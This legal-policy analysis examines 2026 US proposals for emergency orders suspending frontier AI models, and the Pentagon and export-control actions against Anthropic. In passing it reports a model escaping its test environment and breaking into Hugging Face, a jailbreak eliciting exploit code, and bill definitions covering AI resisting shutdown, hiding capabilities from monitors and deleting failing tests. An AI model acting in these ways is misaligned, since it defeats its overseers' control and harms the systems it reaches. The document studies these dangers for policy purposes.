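# Emergency powers to suspend frontier AI models: time limits, judicial review and exclusivity clauses

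## What an emergency suspension order is and where the law stands

An emergency suspension order is a binding government order that stops or restricts the development, deployment or internal use of a named AI model because of an urgent danger. American regulators already hold comparable powers over aircraft, pesticides, drugs and mines, but no federal statute expressly gives an official this power over AI models. Three drafts from 2026 would do so: two bills in the House of Representatives and a text that the AI company Anthropic wrote and circulated among lawmakers.

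The most detailed of them is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and its section 8 gives a fair picture of such an order. The Secretary of Commerce determines, first provisionally and later in a full written finding, that a company's work with a particular model presents "a present or impending catastrophic risk" (roughly, mass casualties or very large property damage). The order names the developer and the model, describes the conduct that creates the danger, lists what must stop and by when, and sets out the conditions on which the Secretary will lift it. It takes effect as soon as the government serves it on the developer. Unlike a ban, it expires after a fixed period unless the Secretary makes a further finding.

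### How it differs from other ways of stopping a model

Governments have several older tools that look similar, and the debate in Congress often runs them together.

Under a licensing system, nobody may train or sell a model until an official agrees, so any delay holds up the applicant. Under an emergency power, the developer may go ahead unless the government intervenes. The licences in the FRONTIER Act are for inspectors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside assessors that the largest developers would have to retain and that would have to alert the Secretary when they find an imminent catastrophic risk.

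A recall retrieves or repairs goods that customers already have. An AI model may need to be stopped before it has any customers, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access without collecting anything. If a developer has published the model's weights (the numerical parameters adjusted in training), neither a recall nor a suspension order will bring back copies already downloaded.

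Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a suspension order based on a finding of danger, without finding that the developer breached a duty. A company that has followed every rule could therefore receive one. Fines punish a breach after it happens, and under the Act they apply to those who disobey a suspension order.

Export controls restrict which foreign countries or foreign nationals may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to a danger that arises at home. The Commerce Department nonetheless used them in 2026 against two of Anthropic's models, a step that Rep. Lieu's office described as awkward in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

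A judge issues a court injunction in a lawsuit, and the party requesting it normally has to show that somebody has broken the law or is about to. Anthropic's draft is similar in that a judge would issue the order, but the ground would be the danger posed by the AI model, and only the Commerce Department could request it.

Finally, a developer can pause on its own, but no outsider can stop it from resuming. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 has the same weakness. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about internal and external auditors.

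### Which models and which activities

Under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, such as additions and multiplications. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to do that many. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that shapes a finished model's behaviour), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

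Computing power is an imperfect proxy for danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A model below the threshold falls outside section 8, however dangerous it proves to be, unless it is derived from a model already under an order. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary adjust the threshold by regulation, but only upwards. This restriction makes sense for sparing ordinary models from paperwork as computing gets cheaper, but less sense for an emergency power, because the worrying model may well be small and efficient.

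The activities need more care, because the three words "development", "deployment" and "internal use" decide how early the government can step in.

Development means training and fine-tuning a model, and testing it along the way. Deployment means making it available to others. The FRONTIER Act defines only deployment, as giving a third party access to use, modify or copy the model, or to combine it with other software. The definition excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a laboratory that gives outside testers access to an unreleased model has not deployed it. That testing presumably counts as development, but the bill does not define development.

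Internal use is a developer's own use of a model inside the company, whether or not the model has been released. The bill does not define this term either, and it may matter more than the other two. If an order could cover only deployment, a company could withdraw a dangerous model from the public and keep running it at full scale on its own machines. Testing also carries risks. Lieu's office cites two incidents as the reason for its bill. In one of them, according to the office, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A power limited to public release would have come too late to prevent that incident.

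### The three texts

Under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the Secretary of Commerce would issue the orders after consulting the new Under Secretary, but would not need that officer's agreement. The bill comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs the House Task Force on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they published on June 4, 2026. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, they split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The House Science Committee approved its share in July. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where it remained in mid-September. At that point he hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might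 be ready for a floor vote in December.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu's office describes a graduated response, with more severe measures for more severe incidents. A shutdown order would be of little use if the company had no working means of obeying it, but negotiators could still separate the two provisions. When AP surveyed the leading proposals in December, it described the kill switch as the developers' duty to be able to stop their systems and did not mention a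 government power to make them do so. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* summarised the bill in the same way in September.

No member of Congress has introduced Anthropic's draft as a bill. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026, and *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft. Under the draft, Commerce officials who concluded that a model posed an imminent risk would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Advocates of stricter rules immediately objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety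 bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within days Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the draft's wording on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.

The company that wrote this last text could itself receive a suspension order, so it has an obvious interest in a slow and narrow procedure. It has also recently faced a government restriction under a law made for something else, so it is not unreasonable for it to want a judge between it and the government. The draft should be assessed on its provisions.

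### The position in December 2026

None of the three texts is law. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary review of frontier models and disclaimed mandatory licensing, so the government gains no new ground for stopping a developer that declines the review.

The FRONTIER Act has changed since the summer, and a revised summary of the bill is dated November 19, 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report from that month that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also widen the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.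 None of these reported changes concerns the emergency orders in section 8. Losing the Republican co-author would still matter for that power, because much of the bill's standing came from having a sponsor in each party.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz (both Republicans) and Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent September working on their own bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that the bill might be released within a week, and that her sources thought it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The negotiators had not released a text.

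Accounts of the talks suggest that negotiators are discussing a suspension power for the Senate AI bill but have not agreed on one. Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators wanted the power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies. Reuters was more cautious in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Its sources, a Senate aide and a lobbyist, said the Secretary of Commerce would be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The negotiators were still debating how to involve the federal courts in blocking models and had not settled how much power the government should have. Reuters also wrote that companies could challenge a blocking decision in court, which suggests that courts would review decisions afterward rather than approve them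 beforehand. The blocking it described applied to the release of a model, and the article did not mention development or internal use.

The talks then stopped. By September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar had both told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz left any committee vote to the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a claim from Punchbowl's unnamed sources that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold, but this is a second-hand headline and therefore weak evidence.

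In the November 3 midterm elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count, and they take control of both chambers in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then expires, so the sponsors of both House bills will have to introduce them again. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, a spokeswoman for the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, promised an ambitious AI agenda for January, and Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

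Trump remains president, and in September he suggested that he would not sign new AI rules because he considers existing authorities sufficient. If every member votes, overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about thirty House Republicans and eleven Republican senators. Even ending a Senate filibuster would take four Republicans. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for frontier model safety laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. An expert interviewed by AP advised Democrats to align their proposals with the White House's March 2026 legislative framework. AP's list of the framework's aims includes children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, but not catastrophic risk.

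Another obstacle is the preemption of state AI law. The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the Senate plan all pair the federal suspension power with some preemption, and lawmakers had still not agreed on preemption in early December. A suspension power that members of both parties could accept may therefore be delayed or fail because of a dispute over what California and New York can require of developers.

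Whoever takes up the drafting in January will find that the existing texts differ on some basic choices. In the table, the entries for the AI Kill Switch Act come from its sponsors' announcement, and those for Anthropic's draft come from press accounts of the leaked text.

| Design question | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a model must stop? | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A federal judge, at the request of Commerce |
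| When does a court come in? | After a final order, if the developer sues (constitutional claims may come earlier) | The announcement mentions no court | Before any suspension |
| What can the order do? | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use, wholly or in part | Anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown | Block a model's release or use |
| Who alerts the government? | Licensed outside assessors, and developers | Reports of incidents | Registered outside evaluators, and developers |
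| Are other federal routes closed? | Yes, for action on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and the President is bound too | The announcement mentions no such rule | Yes, no other agency or official may suspend a model |

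## Why a dedicated power is proposed: the restrictions of 2026

The federal government restricted Anthropic twice in 2026 without any of the powers in these drafts. In February and March, the Pentagon used procurement law to label the company a supply-chain risk. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, and for more than two weeks Americans could not use them either. Both episodes are relevant to the case for a dedicated power, but only the June one concerned what the public might do with a model.

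### The supply-chain designation

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused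 publicly on February 26.

The next afternoon President Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. He did not sign the formal determination until March 3, and Anthropic received a letter the following day. The designation took effect immediately and had no end date. Anthropic had three days' warning of the threat but no chance to answer the findings beforehand. It had thirty days to appeal, and it saw the supporting documents only after it sued.

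Hegseth relied on two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, arose from Congress's concern in 2010 that foreign suppliers might tamper with military technology. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. He must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that it covers sabotage by "any person", including one who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Hegseth also found an urgent national security interest under this statute and gave that as his ground for acting at once.

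Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had grown hostile in the press during the negotiations. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The memorandum also did not explain why the Pentagon's own testing of each model would fail to detect tampering. On March 4, the day the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

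The designation had commercial effects but never stopped the public from using Claude. Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began removing Claude within days, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them. Anthropic, itself a party to the litigation, estimated that the full restrictions would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026.

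#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because each statute has its own route to court. A company excluded under § 4713 has 60 days to petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On March 9, Anthropic filed that petition and also challenged the § 3252 designation and the two social media orders in a federal trial court in San Francisco.

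Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, blocking the measures while the San Francisco case continued. The government had argued that the posts by Trump and Hegseth had no legal standing and so could not have caused irreparable harm. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), Lin wrote that nothing in the statute supported the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government. Her injunction still allowed the Pentagon to switch suppliers by ordinary means. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

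On April 8 that court refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, although it agreed that the case needed a quick decision, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reported. The § 4713 designation therefore remained in force while the other was on hold.

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it the hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires before such a penalty. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, that Hegseth's decision was arbitrary, and that he had exceeded the statute by telling contractors to stop all business with the company. Anthropic lost one main claim, that the President's directive violated the separation of powers. Lin put her ruling on hold for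 seven days so that the Justice Department could appeal, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) recorded that the Pentagon still classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in early September. The Pentagon could still cite the § 4713 designation, which Lin's ruling did not cover.

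On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company "manipulates" a product when it trains restrictions into it, whatever its motive. He accepted that § 3252, which refers to an adversary, requires hostile intent, and that Lin had reasonably found none. The two judges did disagree on the constitutional questions. Lin had concluded that officials were punishing the company for its public criticism, while Katsas concluded that they were reacting to a failed contract negotiation. Lin required a hearing beforehand, but Katsas thought the government's need for speed justified holding one afterwards. He was also sceptical about the damage to Anthropic's reputation, because investors had reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion after the exclusion.

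Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that under the majority's reading the government could label any contractor a supply chain risk if it enforced a lawful restriction that officials disliked. Anthropic said it was "considering all options, including further review", according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon had a serious interest at stake. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, which neither court would have prevented, but it is a weaker justification for banning contractors' unrelated business with the company.

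### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was released to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government letter suspending all foreign nationals' access to both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter cited national security authorities but did not explain the specific concern. A U.S. official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes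 to comply.

The directive's legal basis was the department's power over exports, which it had previously used mainly to control chips and advanced computing hardware. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, called the directive the first known use of its kind. HSF Kramer compares it to the department's growing use of "is informed" letters, which tell a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. These letters let officials act in an afternoon, without a public rule or a warning to the rest of the industry.

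#### Why Americans lost access

The directive restricted access by citizenship, regardless of location, and did not order a general shutdown. Export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the directive covered a Canadian engineer working in Ohio but not an American in Toronto. Anthropic's own non-citizen employees also lost access.

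An online service can usually estimate a customer's location from the internet connection or billing address, but neither establishes nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. Serving anyone whose citizenship it did not know would have risked violating the order. The company therefore disabled both models for every customer that evening, including Americans, whom the government had not asked it to exclude, but kept its other models online.

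#### What the government was worried about

The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found that a certain kind of prompt led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. In its tests, less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran those tests while trying to get its product back on sale, so they deserve less confidence than an independent comparison would. If the results are right, the capability that had alarmed the government was still available in other models after the order took Fable 5 off the market.

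Anthropic then worked with the government on a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks suspect requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

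The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent that time making sure Fable had "alignment" with U.S. interests, according to Fortune (2026). That is a much looser test than whether Anthropic had fixed the bypass. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Most of these commitments have little to do with the Amazon report, though they may be sensible.

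No court ruled on the directive before it ended. Anthropic disagreed with it but obeyed it and chose not to sue. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the loss of access, but the controls ended within days of the first reports of its case. A challenge would have been difficult anyway, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind such controls, exempts the department's actions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which companies sue federal agencies. A developer would have had to rely mostly on the Constitution, or on a claim that the department had exceeded its powers altogether.

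### The argument for a dedicated power

On the day it shut the models down, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Alan Raul, a former White House lawyer, had called for legislation in March, before the export controls. He argued in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026) that governing frontier AI is a "major question", the kind of decision that the Supreme Court reserves for Congress. Raul is not a neutral observer either, since he had signed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case. Rep. Lieu reached a similar conclusion out of concern for public safety. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* quotes him as saying that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government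 needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models.

Put together, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. Some dangers from AI models call for a response within days.
2. A developer may not stop a dangerous model on its own.
3. The laws available today either fit those dangers badly or protect the developer too little.
4. Congress should therefore write a power for this purpose, with a defined trigger, limits and a way to challenge it.

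The conclusion also needs the unlisted assumption that the good such a power would do in real emergencies outweighs the harm officials could do by misusing it. Much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

#### Can a government order arrive in time?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use a law like the AI Kill Switch Act to deal with cyber intrusions. He also thought the bill overreacted to one event. In his view, the OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face had carried out an assigned task and found security weaknesses along the way. He thought this raised real security concerns but did not show that a government-mandated switch was the right answer.

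He is probably right about the fastest attacks. If a system does its damage in an hour, an official who doesn't yet know about it cannot stop it. But a developer can run the same model again the next day, and a model that has helped one person towards a weapon can help another. An order could prevent further harm even if it came too late for the first event.

The June episode also suggests that a company can carry out an order quickly. A widely used model went offline within hours of a letter, three days after the model's release. But Anthropic ran the service itself and obeyed, and neither will always be true. Judging quickly whether an order is justified is harder. In June, officials acted on another company's findings, which Anthropic still maintains revealed nothing unusual. A dedicated power would not by itself improve such evidence. It would need people who could test a claim of danger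 in days, and rules for what to do while they are still unsure.

Thierer's other practical objection is that American law does not govern Chinese systems. If a foreign model can do the same harm, suspending the American one hurts its developer and protects few people. Anthropic's result with Kimi K2.7 fits this concern. The objection is much weaker when the danger comes from the system's own conduct. If a model is breaking into computers against its developer's instructions, equally capable models elsewhere are no reason to leave it running.

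#### Would developers stop without an order?

AI companies sometimes limit or stagger their own releases. In April, Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to selected partners because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. In June, according to reports that HSF Kramer cites, OpenAI staggered the launch of GPT-5.6 after the administration asked it to. The voluntary review that President Trump set up that month gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Thierer would rather see companies compete on safety than work to a government minimum.

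These examples show developers holding back when they share the concern or can accept the delay. Voluntary restraint is harder to rely on when a developer thinks the government is wrong, as Anthropic did in June. It said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new model launches. If compliance had been optional, Anthropic would very probably have kept Fable 5 running, and it may have been right to do so. The argument for a power holds even if developers are not reckless, because they will sometimes disagree with the government about a danger when they have a great deal of money at stake.

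Developers are also under some pressure to join the voluntary system. HSF Kramer points out that a developer now has to consider the threat of sudden export controls if it declines to take part. If cooperation depends partly on that threat, Congress has a reason to specify when officials may impose those controls.

Thierer also worries that regulation creates a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's requirements and then stop trying. This is a fair criticism of a permanent technical duty, such as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. It applies less to the emergency order, which sets no standard that a company could meet in advance.

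#### Are the existing laws good enough?

Trump has said that existing authorities suffice, and the June episode partly supports this view. The government got the model offline the same evening, the company blocked the reported technique, and users had Fable 5 back in under three weeks. HSF Kramer advises that cooperating with regulators may get a company faster and better results than suing them.

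That outcome came quickly, but the directive was poorly suited to the problem. American criminals can exploit software flaws too, and the directive did not cover Americans. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from everyone else. The company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship information. With a working nationality check, a developer could obey the same directive fully and still serve every American user. By its terms, the directive also left Anthropic's American employees free to run both models inside the company, so it would have done little about a model that was dangerous in internal use.

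Procurement law is less suited to the purpose. A supply-chain designation cannot stop general use of a model in an emergency, because it removes the product only from government systems. The Pentagon case is more useful for showing how much a statute's wording matters. The same dispute, involving the same company and officials, led to an unlawful designation under one statute and a lawful one under another, largely because Congress had written "adversary" in the first and "any person" in the second. The National Law Review notes that, on the D.C. Circuit's reading, a software provider might qualify as a risk merely because it can cut off a customer who does not pay. A suspension power with similarly loose wording could reach just as far.

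Congress could address these problems without a dedicated power. It could make the Commerce Department give reasons for its export letters, or narrow § 4713. It could also require checks before release, as Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would do by making a National Security Agency review mandatory. Those changes might well be worthwhile, but some problems will appear only once a model is in use, and reviewers who have already approved it need some means of responding. Anthropic says that it, the U.S. government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet three days after it the government was acting on a reported bypass.

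#### Would officials misuse it?

Thierer considers misuse "far more likely" than successful use. He also raises First Amendment concerns, because a language model is a communications technology and the power to switch it off is partly a power over speech. In 2010 Congress dropped a proposal for an emergency "internet kill switch", partly because of similar concerns.

In the Pentagon dispute, Lin found that senior officials had set out to make an example of a company that criticised them. She also noted that, within days, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and then designated it a threat to national security. It is hard to see how both could have been honest assessments of the same supplier. The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the motive, so the finding of retaliation is disputed, but legislators should take it seriously when deciding what further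 powers to grant. A suspension order could do far more damage than the designation did, since it could take a developer's main product away from all its customers. The mere threat of an order might be enough to win a concession in an unrelated dispute.

Supporters can answer that all of this happened without a dedicated power. They can argue that if none is created, officials will still have the vague laws they used in 2026, while a purpose-built statute would make them name a specific danger and defend it. That argument has some force, but § 3252 also had safeguards on paper. It required a written determination and a finding that no less intrusive measure would do. Hegseth stated that finding in his letter, but Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives the Pentagon had considered.

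A judge protected Anthropic by refusing to take the government's stated grounds at face value. Even so, it took 27 days from Hegseth's post to get the injunction and six months to get the final ruling. In Washington the company got no interim relief. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges at the May hearing questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision. The government would plead urgency in nearly every case under an emergency statute, so judges might well defer more often. The FRONTIER Act's allowance for early constitutional claims, including claims of retaliation, could therefore matter a good deal to a developer that had fallen out with the administration.

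The advocates of stricter rules who objected to Anthropic's draft have the opposite concern, that a dangerous model will be too hard to stop. The two concerns conflict because requiring a hearing or fuller evidence protects a developer from a vindictive official but also delays an honest one. Time limits are easier to reconcile with both concerns, because they let the government act quickly but require it to justify the suspension again before extending it.

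The effect of a dedicated suspension power also depends on whether Congress replaces the existing powers or adds to them. Without an effective exclusivity clause, officials would have one more way to restrict a developer. An official with a grudge would use whichever law required the least justification, and could still send another export-control letter however carefully the new power was limited. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both include wording meant to close off other routes, though whether it would have blocked either of the 2026 actions is a separate question.

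## What must be shown: imminent catastrophic risk

The most important wording in a suspension power is the trigger, which sets out the facts the government must find before it may issue an order. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both require the threat of a very large disaster. The AI Kill Switch Act requires that something has already gone wrong, though the event may be fairly small.

### The three triggers

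Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must find that a developer's work with a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". In the House of Representatives' text, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It is imminent if it is "present or impending". The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

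- It gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. "Property" does not include the value of shares, so a fall in the stock market does not count towards the $1 billion.

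Public information is also excluded, but only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model). A developer could not rely on this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The weapons item in the list has no such qualification, so a developer could argue that help from a rival's model is also "publicly available". Anthropic would have wanted to make that argument in June, when its tests found the disputed capability in other companies' models.

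The harm thresholds use the same figures as SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) shows that they were already in the sponsors' June draft.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of four events qualifies:

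- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

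Only the unintended-conduct item sets a minimum amount of harm. The loss-of-control item is very broad if read literally. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test when its operator wanted the bug fixed has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The bill gives more serious examples, such as disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, but it introduces them with "including", so they do not limit the definition. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which limits the Secretary's response to a trivial event but does not prevent such an event from triggering an order.

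Anthropic's draft is closer to the FRONTIER Act. According to The News International, the draft requires an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its creator's control. Press accounts do not give a definition of "imminent".

| Element | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
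|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage for unintended conduct, no minimum for the other incidents | More than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Probability | "Foreseeable and material" | Not needed, because the incident has happened | A "threat", with no reported figure |
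| Timing | "Present or impending" | Past | "Imminent" |
| Effect of testing | No general exclusion | Incidents in structured testing do not count | Not reported |

### Size, probability and timing

People often call a danger "serious" without saying whether they mean that it would do great harm, is likely or is close. The rules for a suspension power need to specify how great, how likely and how close the harm must be.

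Suppose one model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance, over the next year, of an epidemic that kills a million people, or an expected 1,000 deaths. Another model, used to run hospital equipment, has a 90% chance of causing an accident that kills 40 people and injures nobody else, or an expected 36 deaths. The hospital model falls outside the FRONTIER Act however likely the accident is, because 40 deaths is below the threshold. The epidemic is well above the threshold, but the Secretary would still have to show that a one-in-a-thousand chance is "material".

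The bill does not specify how probable a catastrophe must be. Courts could borrow from securities law, where the Supreme Court in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) judged whether an uncertain merger was material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. Under that approach, a small chance of a huge disaster could qualify. The FRONTIER Act directs outside assessors to consider probability and magnitude when judging whether a developer's precautions are acceptable, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not include that instruction.

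A numerical threshold would look more precise than it is, since nobody can reliably estimate the yearly chance that a particular model will help cause an epidemic. Still, the law could require the Secretary to give a rough range and explain it. Otherwise the Secretary could issue a finding that describes a frightening outcome at length, with little about how likely it is.

### Does "imminent" mean soon?

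The FRONTIER Act's definition of imminent catastrophic risk does not require a disaster to be about to happen, because "present or impending" describes the risk, not the harm. If a model can already help someone build a biological weapon, the risk is arguably present today, even if an attack is years away.

This broad reading has good support in the text. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that courts must follow a statute's explicit definition even if it differs from the word's ordinary meaning. The broad reading also has practical appeal, because a capability may be easiest to contain before anyone has used it, and a Secretary who waited for a specific date and target might act too late.

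The word "imminent" would then exclude almost no catastrophic risks, because every foreseeable and material risk exists as soon as somebody can identify it. The Secretary could suspend a model because of a standing weakness that regulators had plenty of time to address by ordinary means.

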